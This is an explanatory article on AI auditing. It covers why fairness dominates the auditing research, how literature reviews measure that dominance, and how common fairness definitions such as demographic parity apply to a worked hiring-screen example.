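# Fairness in AI auditing: why it dominates the research and how auditors choose among its definitions

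## What an AI audit is and what it measures

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated expectations, by people separate from those who built it. Auditors have examined hiring tools, facial recognition, criminal risk scores, social media recommendation systems, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots). The expectations may concern accuracy, privacy, security, compliance with a particular law, or fairness. Fairness is a common expectation but hard to measure, because people use the word for several different things and an auditor can measure only what someone has defined.

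Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, set four conditions for a study of an algorithm to count as an audit: the assessors work independently of the engineers, the target is a specific, named object, someone has stated the expectations, and the work serves accountability. A paper that trains a toy model and measures its fairness in the abstract is therefore not an audit, though a company's own employees can conduct one if the company keeps them separate from the builders. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, explains accountability through Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five elected barons question the English king, demand redress, and use force if he refused. A body that holds someone to account must be able to obtain information, discuss it with the responsible party and impose a sanction, and an audit mostly supplies the information.

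*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the practice to three older sources. Financial auditing took its modern form after 1844, when a British statute required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution. The third source is a kind of experiment that social scientists have used since the 1950s to detect discrimination that nobody admits to. In the best-known case, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with Black-sounding names. This design, in which matched applications differ only in a signal of group membership, is called a correspondence test. Christian Sandvig and colleagues modeled their 2014 proposal for "auditing algorithms"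 on this method, so in computing the idea was associated with discrimination from the start.

### Who audits, what they examine, and when

A hiring screen is software that reads job applications and decides which ones go forward to a recruiter. Several quite different investigations of it could be called "audits".

AI audits can be internal or external, but the literature defines these terms in different ways. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an internal audit as one done by the organisation's own audit team and an external audit as one done by any outsider. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship to the audited company as internal, including hired consultants. A firm that an employer pays to examine its hiring screen is therefore external under the first definition and internal under the second. Knowing who chose and paid the auditor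 is thus more informative than knowing whether the audit was called internal or external.

More independent auditors usually have less access to the systems they audit. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy's *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), in-house teams usually have "white-box" access to the model's internals and training data, while outside researchers and civil society groups usually have "black-box" access, meaning that they can send inputs and observe the outputs. Outsiders can publish what they like, but in-house teams, as Verma and colleagues note, rarely publish, and the public doubts their independence. One civil society auditor interviewed for Ojewale, Steed and colleagues' *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) complained that companies mostly give access to people willing to say nice things about the technology.

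Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander separates narrow audits, which feed a system inputs and study its outputs, from broad ones, which examine how an organisation designs, tests and supervises its systems. A narrow audit of the hiring screen might submit thousands of applications and compare the results by sex. It needs no permission from the vendor if the screen is open to the public. A broad audit would look at where the training data came from, who tested the screen before launch and who has the authority to switch it off. A broad audit is more likely to find the cause of a disparity, but it can do little without the company's cooperation.

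The case for looking beyond the algorithm has recently gained support in work on AI safety and security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about the whole drawn from a test of one part. They write about the companies with the most capable models, but the warning also applies to fairness. For example, a hiring screen might score two groups alike while recruiters override its scores more often for one of them. A test of the software alone would miss this.

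Finally, audits differ in timing. Before deployment, auditors work with historical data and can still prevent harm. After deployment, they study decisions about real applicants, which can differ from the test data because, for example, a different mix of people applies or applicants learn what the software rewards. Audits can also take place during a limited release or between redesigns. No audit stays valid indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold.

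### Four stages, and the one that fixes the meaning of fairness

However they differ, audits tend to follow a similar course. Birhane and colleagues describe four stages, not all of which occur in every audit:

1. **Finding the harm.** The auditor identifies the system, the people it may hurt and the way it may hurt them. For the hiring screen this could begin with complaints from rejected applicants.
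2. **Naming the standard.** The auditor states what the system must do to pass.
3. **Testing.** The auditor gathers data and compares the system's behaviour with the standard.
4. **Reporting.** The auditor tells the company, a regulator or the public what the test found, and may press for changes.

Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into seven stages, splitting data collection and reporting into smaller steps, but the order is much the same.

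An auditor has to settle what fairness means when naming the standard, because the rest is calculation. Until then, "the screen treats people unfairly" is only a suspicion. A standard can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as tight as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats it as a sign of trouble if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's. Of the 390 audit tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued, about half help with standards, while only two help with communicating results. Yet one of the 35 practitioners they interviewed still described the problem as "What are we auditing for?" The count of standards tools overstates the help available, since about 75 of them are statements of principle and the like, which set out broad goals that the auditor must turn into something measurable. Only six tools offered a way to set standards together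 with the people affected.

Failing to set a clear standard can do real damage. The usual example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US criminal courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly classed as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. The two sides were judging the tool by different standards, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues take the case to show that analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when fairness is not clearly specified.

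### Bias, discrimination, fairness and justice

Part of the muddle comes from four words that many writers use interchangeably.

"Bias" has a statistical meaning and a social one. In statistics, it is a systematic gap between an estimate and the thing estimated. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use the social meaning, in which bias is a computer system's systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage some people in favour of others. A system can be biased in one sense but not the other. For example, a screening tool might predict supervisors' ratings without systematic error in a firm whose supervisors underrate women. Its predictions would be statistically unbiased but would still unfairly disadvantage women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes a similar point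 about the phrase "gender bias", which covers both statistical error and the amplification of existing discrimination, and cites an algorithm of the Austrian public employment service as an example.

"Discrimination" is narrower. It concerns treatment or disadvantage connected with membership of a group, and its legal meaning varies by country. European Union law, for instance, covers both openly worse treatment on a protected ground and neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. A difference in outcomes between groups is therefore not in itself discrimination, but Grazioso and colleagues explain that it may be enough for a court to presume discrimination until the other side proves otherwise. Different treatment also does not always wrong someone. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) gives the example of allocating medical resources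 according to patients' risk factors.

Fairness is a broader idea than non-discrimination. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) describes a usage in which unfairness covers any violation of principles of justice or proper treatment. A screening tool that lost every tenth application would be unfair to those applicants without discriminating against any group.

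"Justice" refers to the principles behind such judgements, and it covers the institutions and conditions that shape people's lives as well as individual decisions. Suppose that few applicants from one district hold the required certificate because the district's schools are poor. That injustice happened years before anyone applied, so counting the screen's decisions will not reveal it. According to the same position paper, research on algorithmic fairness tends to focus on measuring discrimination and gives less attention to this structural side of justice.

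### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

A rejected applicant may object to the result or to the way the employer reached it. Psychologists and organisational researchers have long distinguished these objections, and Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) summarise their terms in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*. Distributive justice concerns whether outcomes follow an accepted norm such as equality, merit or need. Procedural justice concerns whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial. Interactional justice concerns whether people receive an adequate explanation and respectful treatment. For an auditor, the main divide is between distributive justice and the other two.

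Equal outcomes do not guarantee an equal process. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that two models can produce identical distributions of predictions while one of them judges different groups by entirely different criteria. A hiring screen could select men for their experience and women for their unbroken employment history, select the same share of each group, and pass any test based only on who was selected. The survey also reports that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the process was fair, a finding researchers have replicated in legal, medical and economic settings.

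Procedural fairness has at least three parts: reasons for a decision, a way to contest it, and redress. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the example of a woman refused a loan by an algorithm to show that reasons alone are not enough. She may understand why she was refused, but to challenge the refusal she would also have to check that the lender's data about her were accurate, test whether different facts would have changed the answer, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly addressed this in 2025, when it held that people subject to certain automated decisions are owed an explanation clear enough to let them contest the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats the ability to contest a decision as what gives reasons their force. It calls for a review within a fixed time and a remedy tied to the stated reasons.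 For a private company, this could mean an appeals unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

Two American lawsuits over hiring software show the divide. Workday, which sells human-resources software, must face claims in California that its screening tools unlawfully rejected job applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That complaint is mainly about outcomes. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold, another vendor, allege that the company did not let them see or correct the information it held about them, Fortune (2026) reports. Their allegation does not depend on whether Eightfold selected every group at the same rate.

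The two kinds of fairness also require different evidence. An auditor can study outcomes by counting decisions, but to study procedure the auditor has to read the rejection letters, find out whether anyone answers an appeal, and follow a few appeals to the end. Lindermayr and colleagues observe that the formal measures common in computer science are weakest on procedure, specifically on explanation, respectful treatment and the right to contest a decision. Their framework for combining the two kinds of fairness is still theoretical.

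### A hiring screen in numbers

Most measures of outcomes start from a count of right and wrong decisions in each group. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the screen selects some applicants from each. An applicant is "suitable" if they would do the job well.

**Group A**

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 100 | 500 |
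| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

**Group B**

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Rejected | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tables assume that the auditor knows which applicants are suitable, including those who were rejected. Real auditors seldom know this, because an employer does not find out how the people it rejected would have performed.

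The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the system is meant to predict, here suitability. It does not depend on the screen's decisions, and is 50% in group A (500 of 1,000 applicants) and 20% in group B (200 of 1,000). The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the screen selects, rightly or wrongly. It is 50% in group A and 32% in group B.

Applicants whom the screen selects are called positives. A *true positive* is suitable for the job, and a *false positive* is not. Suitable applicants whom the screen rejects are false negatives, and unsuitable applicants whom it rejects are true negatives. The *true positive rate* is the share of suitable applicants whom the screen selects, which is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The *false positive rate* is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects, which is 20% in both groups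 (100 of 500 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B).

*Precision* is the share of applicants selected by the screen who are suitable. It is 80% in group A (400 of 500) and 50% in group B (160 of 320).

Precision differs so much between the two groups because their base rates differ, even though the screen selects the same share of suitable applicants in both groups and the same share of unsuitable ones. Group A has 500 suitable and 500 unsuitable applicants, while group B has 200 suitable and 800 unsuitable. The screen selects one in five unsuitable applicants in each group, which makes 100 mistaken selections in group A and 160 in group B. In group B, the mistaken selections are as numerous as the correct ones.

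## How much auditing research is about fairness, and why

The most direct evidence that fairness dominates auditing research is a literature review by Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), *Ethics-based AI auditing*. It found that 84 of 93 papers discussed "justice and fairness", far more than discussed any other ethical principle. This is a reasonable measure of how many papers mention fairness, but many fewer make it their main subject. Reviewers who define an audit more narrowly rank a different topic first.

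### The count of 84 in 93

Laine and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers that contained the word "auditing" and a term such as "AI" or "algorithm", and got 3,331 hits. They kept 343 papers after reading titles and abstracts, and 110 after reading the full texts. They found another 30 in the reference lists of those papers, which made 140 studies of AI auditing. They judged that 47 of these focused mainly on something else, such as technical matters, and kept the other 93 as "ethics-based". All had appeared in peer-reviewed journals or conference proceedings before March 2022.

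To decide which principles each paper discussed, they took 11 principles from Jobin and colleagues' earlier survey of 84 AI ethics guidelines and listed related terms for each. A paper counted towards every principle whose terms it used in connection with AI auditing.

| Principle | Papers discussing it, out of 93 |
|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 84 (or 83) |
| Transparency | 53 (or 54) |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 42 (or 41) |
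| Responsibility | 38 (or 39) |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 20 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 13 |
| Sustainability, dignity, solidarity | 0 |

The numbers in brackets are included because the counts in the article's section headings and summary table differ by one paper for each of the top four principles. This does not change the ranking.

Fairness is less dominant in AI ethics generally. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several reviews of ethics guidelines, and in each of them fairness shares the lead. Jobin and colleagues found guidelines converging on five principles, including fairness, transparency and non-maleficence. Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines in 2020 and found accountability, fairness and privacy in about 80% of them. So fairness's wide lead in the auditing papers needs an explanation specific to auditing,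 or to how Laine and colleagues counted.

### How the selection affects the figure

Part of the 90% figure results from how the papers were classified. Laine and colleagues classed a paper as ethics-based if it discussed at least one item from a list of principles and requirements that an expert group had written for the European Commission, and fairness is on that list. They then analysed the papers using Jobin's list, partly to avoid circular reasoning, but that list also includes fairness.

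If none of the 47 excluded papers had anything to do with fairness, its share would be 84 of 140, or 60%, which is a rough lower limit. Transparency would also fall, to about 38%, because the expert group's list included it too, along with privacy, accountability and the prevention of harm. The selection therefore raised the figures for several principles, so it cannot explain why fairness came out so far ahead of the others.

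The breadth of the category is a more serious problem. Laine and colleagues gave justice and fairness 17 terms, against eight for transparency and two for privacy. Besides "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination", the 17 include "access", "distribution", "challenge" and "consistency". Requiring a connection with auditing removes some false matches, but auditors often write about access, usually meaning their own access to a company's data. Fairness still leads, however, when only the word "fairness" is counted. It appears in 68 of the 93 papers, more than the 54 that contain any of the eight transparency terms.

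"Fairness" occurs 20 times in the papers' titles and "bias" 11 times, so at most a third of the papers name either one in the title. Titles are a crude guide to a paper's subject, but a better one than whether a term appears somewhere in the text. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that nine in ten of these papers are about fairness.

### Reviews that put another subject first

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, sorted 62 algorithm audits by the main problem each one investigated. Twenty-one studied discrimination, where an algorithm treats or affects people differently because of characteristics such as race, age or location. Twenty-nine studied distortion, Bandy's term for presenting media in a way that obscures reality, for example by favouring one party's news or spreading false information. Seven looked for plain errors, which Bandy calls misjudgement, and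 five for exploitation, such as the misuse of personal data.

Distortion ranked first even though Bandy's search terms favored studies of discrimination. They included "algorithmic bias", "algorithmic discrimination" and "algorithmic fairness", but nothing comparable for misinformation or political slant.

Distortion's lead has since grown. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) applied Bandy's categories to 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Distortion accounted for more than two-thirds of the audits in every year since 2018. Only 46 of the 176 examined differences between social groups, and 38 of those looked at gender. The quality of the information platforms provide has been one of the most common specific topics since 2017.

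Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and counted terms in their abstracts. Among audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts contained "bias" or a variant of it, and 21.2% contained "fairness" or "fair". Some abstracts may contain both, so the share with at least one is between 32.5% and 53.7%. "Accountability" appeared in 13.7% and "transparency" in 12.3%. Fairness terms were more common, but the sample somewhat favours them because 109 of the 341 studies came from databases that the team searched by title, using six keywords that included "bias" and "fairness".

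| Review | What it counted | Share concerned with fairness | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laine and colleagues | 93 ethics-based papers, to early 2022 | 90% discuss it | Justice and fairness |
| Bandy | 62 audits of systems in public or commercial use, 2012–2020 | 34% have discrimination as main subject | Distortion (47%) |
| Urman and colleagues | 176 audits of online platforms, to 2024 | 26% examine a group attribute | Distortion (over two-thirds each year since 2018) |
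| Birhane and colleagues | Abstracts of product, model and algorithm audits, 2018–2022 | 21% use "fairness", 33% use "bias" | "Bias", among words for harms and principles |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team accepted as an audit. Consider a paper that proposes a new way to detect bias and tries it on a standard dataset. Laine and colleagues would include it, since they accepted papers presenting tools for one aspect of auditing, "such as bias". Bandy would not. An audit for Bandy had to be an empirical study of an algorithm in commercial or public use, and 16 of the 61 papers rejected at the last stage were about theory or methods, proposed fairness metrics among them. If all 16 had concerned fairness and Bandy had kept them, discrimination would have led distortion by 37 to 29. (At least one of them was about reducing polarisation in recommender systems, so the real effect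 would have been smaller.)

Urman and colleagues' review covers only systems that members of the public can use directly, so it would exclude an audit of the previous section's hiring screen if only recruiters can operate it. The restriction makes sense because they wanted to compare countries and languages, and researchers anywhere can test Google. But it also excludes police facial recognition and many other systems where unequal treatment is the obvious worry. Of the 176 audits in the review, 78 examined search engines, where people mostly worry about what the results say.

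The word "bias" adds to the confusion. A study that tests whether a search engine favours one political party is an audit for bias in ordinary English, so it can count towards Laine and colleagues' fairness category, but Bandy would call it distortion. Work by Kulshrestha and colleagues has been treated both ways. Bandy lists audits of Twitter and Google search under distortion, while Laine and colleagues describe the Kulshrestha group's work on search engines as an effort to decrease discrimination against users. Bandy even describes distortion as discrimination against groups of media instead of groups of people. A reader who accepts that analogy could count most of the field as fairness research, but the term would then be too broad to be of much use.

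For fairness between groups of people, the narrower measures roughly agree: 34% in Bandy's review, 26% in Urman and colleagues', and at most a third based on the titles in Laine and colleagues'. These figures come from different samples and methods, so the match may be partly luck. Still, all of these reviews are consistent with fairness being discussed in almost all auditing research and being the main subject of perhaps a quarter to a third of it, which makes fairness dominant only in how widely it is discussed.

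### What auditors working for companies test

Published papers may be a poor guide to what paying clients ask for. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries who conduct or coordinate AI ethics audits. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five audited their own systems. The interviewers asked what an audit covered, why clients wanted one, which activities it involved and how to tell whether it had succeeded. They then coded the transcripts by topic.

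They describe the audits as "hyper-focused" on bias, privacy and explainability, at the expense of principles that are harder to put in technical terms. Most of the work was identifying risks, often with scorecards and questionnaires, and checking that models worked properly. The most common model check was fairness testing, including analysis of disparate impact, the legal term for unjustified disadvantage from a neutral-looking practice. Auditors often judged their own success by fairness too. One described the "really good feeling" of telling a client that removing 20 features had left a model with far less disparate impact.

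The same auditors were very unsure whether they were measuring the right thing. Many said that no standard tests existed even for common problems such as algorithmic bias. One internal auditor in Canada at first planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each system fair or unfair, but gave this up after reading more about the subject. Auditors also spent much of their time with data scientists, engineers and compliance staff, and seldom spoke to the public or to vulnerable groups. When model performance and fairness conflicted, the client usually decided how to trade one off against the other.

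These interviews suggest that fairness is central to commercial practice, but as one of three priorities. The evidence is limited because every interviewee came from the private sector, two-thirds of the people invited did not take part, and the researchers found many contacts through LinkedIn and personal networks. The interviews also took place between April and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show what auditors of chatbots do now.

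Other kinds of auditor also seem to be interested in fairness. Birhane and colleagues summarise the harms that auditors investigate in seven settings, from journalism and civil society to law firms and government agencies. They list some form of racial or group disparity for all seven settings, and privacy for six. Because they summarise selected examples and give no counts, their list doesn't show which concern auditors investigate most.

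### Why fairness gets so much attention

There are five plausible explanations for why so much auditing research is about fairness: fairness is easy to measure, regulators care about it, auditing began as a way to detect discrimination, a few early cases became famous, and tools for fairness testing are plentiful. The first two have the most direct evidence, while the others rest mainly on the history of the field.

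Ease of measurement may be one reason auditing research focuses on fairness. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) gathered 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the same 11 principles that Laine and colleagues used. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles share the rest.

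Of the fairness measures, 87.5% examine the model or its output. An auditor who has a spreadsheet of decisions with a column for group membership can calculate many of them in an afternoon. In the hiring example, the auditor needs only two divisions to find that the screen selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. By contrast, 96.4% of the trust measures, and all the measures of dignity, solidarity and autonomy, concern the interaction between a user and the system's output. An auditor generally has to watch people use the system, or ask them about it, to measure these.

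Laine and colleagues reached a similar view from the auditing literature. They call the narrow focus on bias understandable because bias "lends itself to formal operationalization and technical mitigation methods".

Ease of measurement probably helps to explain why auditors study fairness more than dignity, but it does less to explain why they study fairness more than accuracy. A system's overall accuracy is easier to calculate than its accuracy for each group, yet only seven of Bandy's 62 audits concentrated on errors as such. Many platform auditors have also turned to information quality, even though somebody has to judge whether a search result is reliable. Researchers may have invented hundreds of fairness measures because they already cared about fairness, in which case the measures are a result of its popularity as well as a cause. Disagreement over what fairness means would also increase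 the number of measures.

Schiff and colleagues coded 324 remarks about why companies commission audits. Regulation came up in 104 of them and reputation in 69. Clients' worries about regulation also shaped what auditors tested. Interviewees mentioned the European Union's AI Act most often, and some mentioned New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. Much of the concern was about future rules, since the AI Act was still a proposal at the time. One auditor doubted that companies would "feel the heat for several years".

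This is good evidence about why companies pay for audits, but weaker evidence about why the audits concentrate on fairness. Interviewees also mentioned Europe's separate privacy laws, so regulation explains the attention to bias, privacy and explainability together better than it explains the attention to fairness alone. The new laws also can't explain much of the academic research, because the earliest audit in Bandy's review dates from 2012, and Laine and colleagues stopped their search when the AI Act was still a draft. Older discrimination law may have had an influence, but neither review tested for it.

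Algorithm auditing grew partly out of correspondence tests, and Bandy traces the original audit studies to government economists who were looking for racial discrimination in housing. Discrimination accounts for a larger share of early algorithm audits than of later ones, as we would expect if that origin shaped the research. Of the 11 audits in Bandy's collection from 2012 to 2016, seven concerned discrimination and three distortion. Of the 51 from 2017 to 2020, 14 concerned discrimination and 26 distortion.

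The pattern is weaker than it looks, because four of the seven early studies were about online prices, such as whether a shop charged visitors from different places different amounts for the same item. Some of these did not examine race or sex at all. Only the other three were close in subject to the old experiments. Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record beside names associated with Black people, Noble studied the sexualised results that Google returned for "black girls", and Kay and colleagues found that image searches for occupations exaggerated gender stereotypes. Eleven studies is also a very small sample, and Bandy suspects that the database search missed papers from before 2016. The field plausibly took its first questions from the old experiments, but platform auditors still moved on to others.

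Birhane and colleagues credit *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini's 2018 audit of commercial facial analysis, with helping to establish algorithm auditing as a field. The audit compared how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified faces of different skin tones and sexes. Face++ misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. The method was simple to copy, and Bandy writes that many later audits of computer vision stem from it. All five vision audits in the collection are about discrimination. ProPublica's report on COMPAS is the other widely cited early case. Both studies influenced the field, but it is hard to measure how much because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without them.

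**The availability of tools may also explain the focus on fairness.** Packages such as AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit for detecting and reducing bias in models, let developers run fairness tests without writing them from scratch. Four of the 23 organisations in Schiff and colleagues' study sold software for assessing AI ethics principles, typically bias, privacy or explainability. Rismani and colleagues lend this explanation some support by citing earlier research suggesting that convenience, precedent and the availability of tools influence the choice of measures more than systematic reasoning does. But tools are easiest to build for things that are already easy to measure, so this explanation is hard to separate from the first one. Tools also affect the count itself. Of the 93 papers, 29 took a "design science" approach, which means the research involved building something, such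 as a method or a piece of software. Counting bias detectors as auditing research makes the field appear more interested in bias than it would if only audits were counted.

Auditors may also keep looking for unequal treatment because they keep finding it. Bandy's collection includes a study in which advertisements for science and engineering careers reached fewer women than men, even though the advertiser had chosen gender-neutral settings. In another, workers whom users perceived as Black tended to rank lower in the search results of an online marketplace for odd jobs. Published audits show that such problems occur, but they can't show how common they are, because they don't reveal how often auditors looked and found nothing.

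### What audits leave out

Laine and colleagues' zeros for sustainability, dignity and solidarity come from a sample of 93 papers, and research on these subjects is rare but does exist. Birhane and colleagues, who accept a wider range of work, cite studies of AI's environmental costs among what they call ecosystem audits, which examine the communities and surroundings of a system as well as the software. Rismani and colleagues found a few measures of dignity and solidarity.

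Laine and colleagues suggest that the missing principles all concern society or the environment as a whole, whereas fairness concerns individuals and definable groups. They also name job losses and autonomous weapons as ethical issues that audits leave out. They note that none of the 93 papers addressed managers, who would have to act on most findings.

Fairness research itself has gaps. Laine and colleagues observe that audits typically compare groups and pay less attention to whether similar individuals receive similar treatment. "Fairness" and "bias" were the most common of their 17 terms, which also included "remedy", "redress" and "challenge". This is consistent with Lindermayr and colleagues' finding that computer science's formal measures are weak on procedure, so even a large body of fairness research may offer little to an applicant who wants to contest a rejection.

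The research also concentrates on the United States and on English. In Urman and colleagues' sample of 176 platform audits, 100 included data from the United States and about three-quarters focused on English. Five covered Chinese and none covered Hindi. Of the 17 audits that examined race or ethnicity, 11 covered only the United States. Findings about groups in one country may not apply to groups in another, so less is known about fairness in most of the world than the amount of research suggests.

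Finally, few audits examine how the parts of a system work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on such audits. The 4,259 included duplicates and many papers on other subjects, so 58 out of 4,259 is not these audits' share of all audits. They assess whether a system's components are compatible, whether the system is complete and whether anyone oversees it. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one. Health care was the most common application, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%.

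### Whether safety audits are changing the balance

Since 2022, much of the public debate about AI has shifted to general-purpose models and to dangers such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. If auditors have shifted their attention too, fairness may no longer be their most common topic, but the available reviews don't show whether this has happened.

Urman and colleagues found 176 audits up to the end of 2024, of which 13 examined generative AI, the first in 2023. They think the true number is higher because researchers who test these models often don't call their work an "audit", so a search for auditing terms misses it. Audits of generative AI can also be about fairness, and the 13 include work on gender bias. Davis and colleagues published their review in August 2026 but searched in November 2024. Of their documents, 29.3% covered general-purpose,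 generative or multimodal systems (those that handle more than one medium, such as text and images). They, too, left out benchmarks and other evaluations that did not mention auditing. Rismani and colleagues' main search covered papers only up to August 2023, so all three reviews, though recently published, rely on rather old evidence.

The meaning of "auditing" may be about to change. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as outsiders with access to non-public information rigorously verifying leading developers' claims about safety and security. They present this as a goal and write that most outside assessments today still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Their proposal shows their ambition but is little help in estimating how many such audits exist.

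If the term catches on, however, the next reviewers to search for "audit" will find safety and security tests that earlier searches missed. The share of papers about fairness would then fall even if researchers published as many fairness audits as before. Part of any future decline will come from relabelling, just as part of fairness's present lead comes from calling bias-detection methods audits. To find out whether auditors' interests had changed, a reviewer would have to search for evaluations under all their names, apply one definition of an audit throughout, and compare the numbers of studies as well as the shares.

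## The main definitions of fairness, worked on one example

Researchers have proposed more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness for systems that accept or reject people. In the conference tutorial *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, Narayanan (2018) urged computer scientists to welcome the variety. People disagree about what fairness requires, and the definitions make their different views precise. Narayanan thinks no technical argument can settle a moral disagreement.

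Some of the variety is only verbal. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Depending on the paper, the requirement to select two groups equally often goes by "demographic parity", "statistical parity", "group fairness" or "equal acceptance rate". Sorting the definitions by what they compare leaves a handful of ideas:

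- **Decisions alone:** demographic parity and conditional demographic parity.
- **Decisions about people with the same true outcome:** equal opportunity and equalized odds.
- **True outcomes of people with the same decision or score:** predictive parity and calibration.
- **Shares of correct decisions:** equal accuracy.
- **Similar individuals:** individual fairness.
- **One person and a hypothetical version of that person:** counterfactual fairness.

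In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett call equalized odds "separation" and calibration within each group "sufficiency," names common among theorists.

In the hiring example, group A has 500 suitable and 500 unsuitable applicants, and the screen selects 400 of the suitable ones and 100 of the unsuitable ones. Group B has 200 suitable and 800 unsuitable applicants, and the screen selects 160 of each. In the formulas below, P(selected | A) means the share of group A that the screen selects, and P(selected | suitable, A) means the share of group A's suitable applicants that it selects. The formulas require exact equality, but auditors allow some difference in practice. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) points out that how much is tolerable depends on the legal, ethical or practical setting.

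### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the screen to select the same share of each group:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

This definition is the easiest to test on real applicants because the auditor needs only each applicant's group and the decision, not whether the applicant would have done the job well. The hiring screen selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so it fails this definition.

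An auditor can report the size of the failure as a difference (18 percentage points) or as an impact ratio (0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64), and the two can lead to opposite verdicts. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) presents an open-source tool that calculates 13 fairness measures, including these two. Its demonstration sets the tolerance at 0.2, which allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points and a ratio as low as 0.8. With those settings, the hiring screen would pass on the difference but fail on the ratio.

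The ratio also misleads if the auditor counts an unwanted result as the positive one. Yuan and Wang ran their tool on ProPublica's data about COMPAS, the criminal risk score, and counted a medium or high score as "positive". Black defendants received those scores 1.81 times as often as other defendants, and the tool recorded a pass because 1.81 is more than 0.8. Yuan and Wang explain that this test suits only results that benefit the person, and a high risk score harms them. Their figures imply that about 42% of Black defendants and 68% of the others got a low score, a ratio of about 0.62, which fails the test.

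Equal selection rates don't guarantee careful selection. The employer could reach parity by picking another 180 people at random from the 680 that the screen rejected in group B. Only 40 of the 680 are suitable, so the draw would add about 11 suitable people, and precision in group B would fall from 50% to 34%. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) warns that a hostile employer might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later.

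### Conditional demographic parity

A gap in selection rates can come from something that the employer has good reason to consider. Conditional demographic parity therefore compares only people who are alike in some legitimate factor L, and requires equal selection rates at every value of it:

P(selected | L, A) = P(selected | L, B)

Suppose a company hiring delivery drivers gets 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants have a driving licence, and in group B, 40 do. The company selects half of the licensed applicants in each group and none of the others, so it takes 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. This fails demographic parity badly, but it satisfies conditional demographic parity, because the company selects applicants with the same licence status at the same rate in both groups.

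If the job were office work, the arithmetic would be the same, but requiring a licence would be a poor justification for the difference between the groups. An employer could even add the requirement to keep group B out. The auditor therefore needs the decision, group and factor L for each applicant, and an argument that L should affect the decision.

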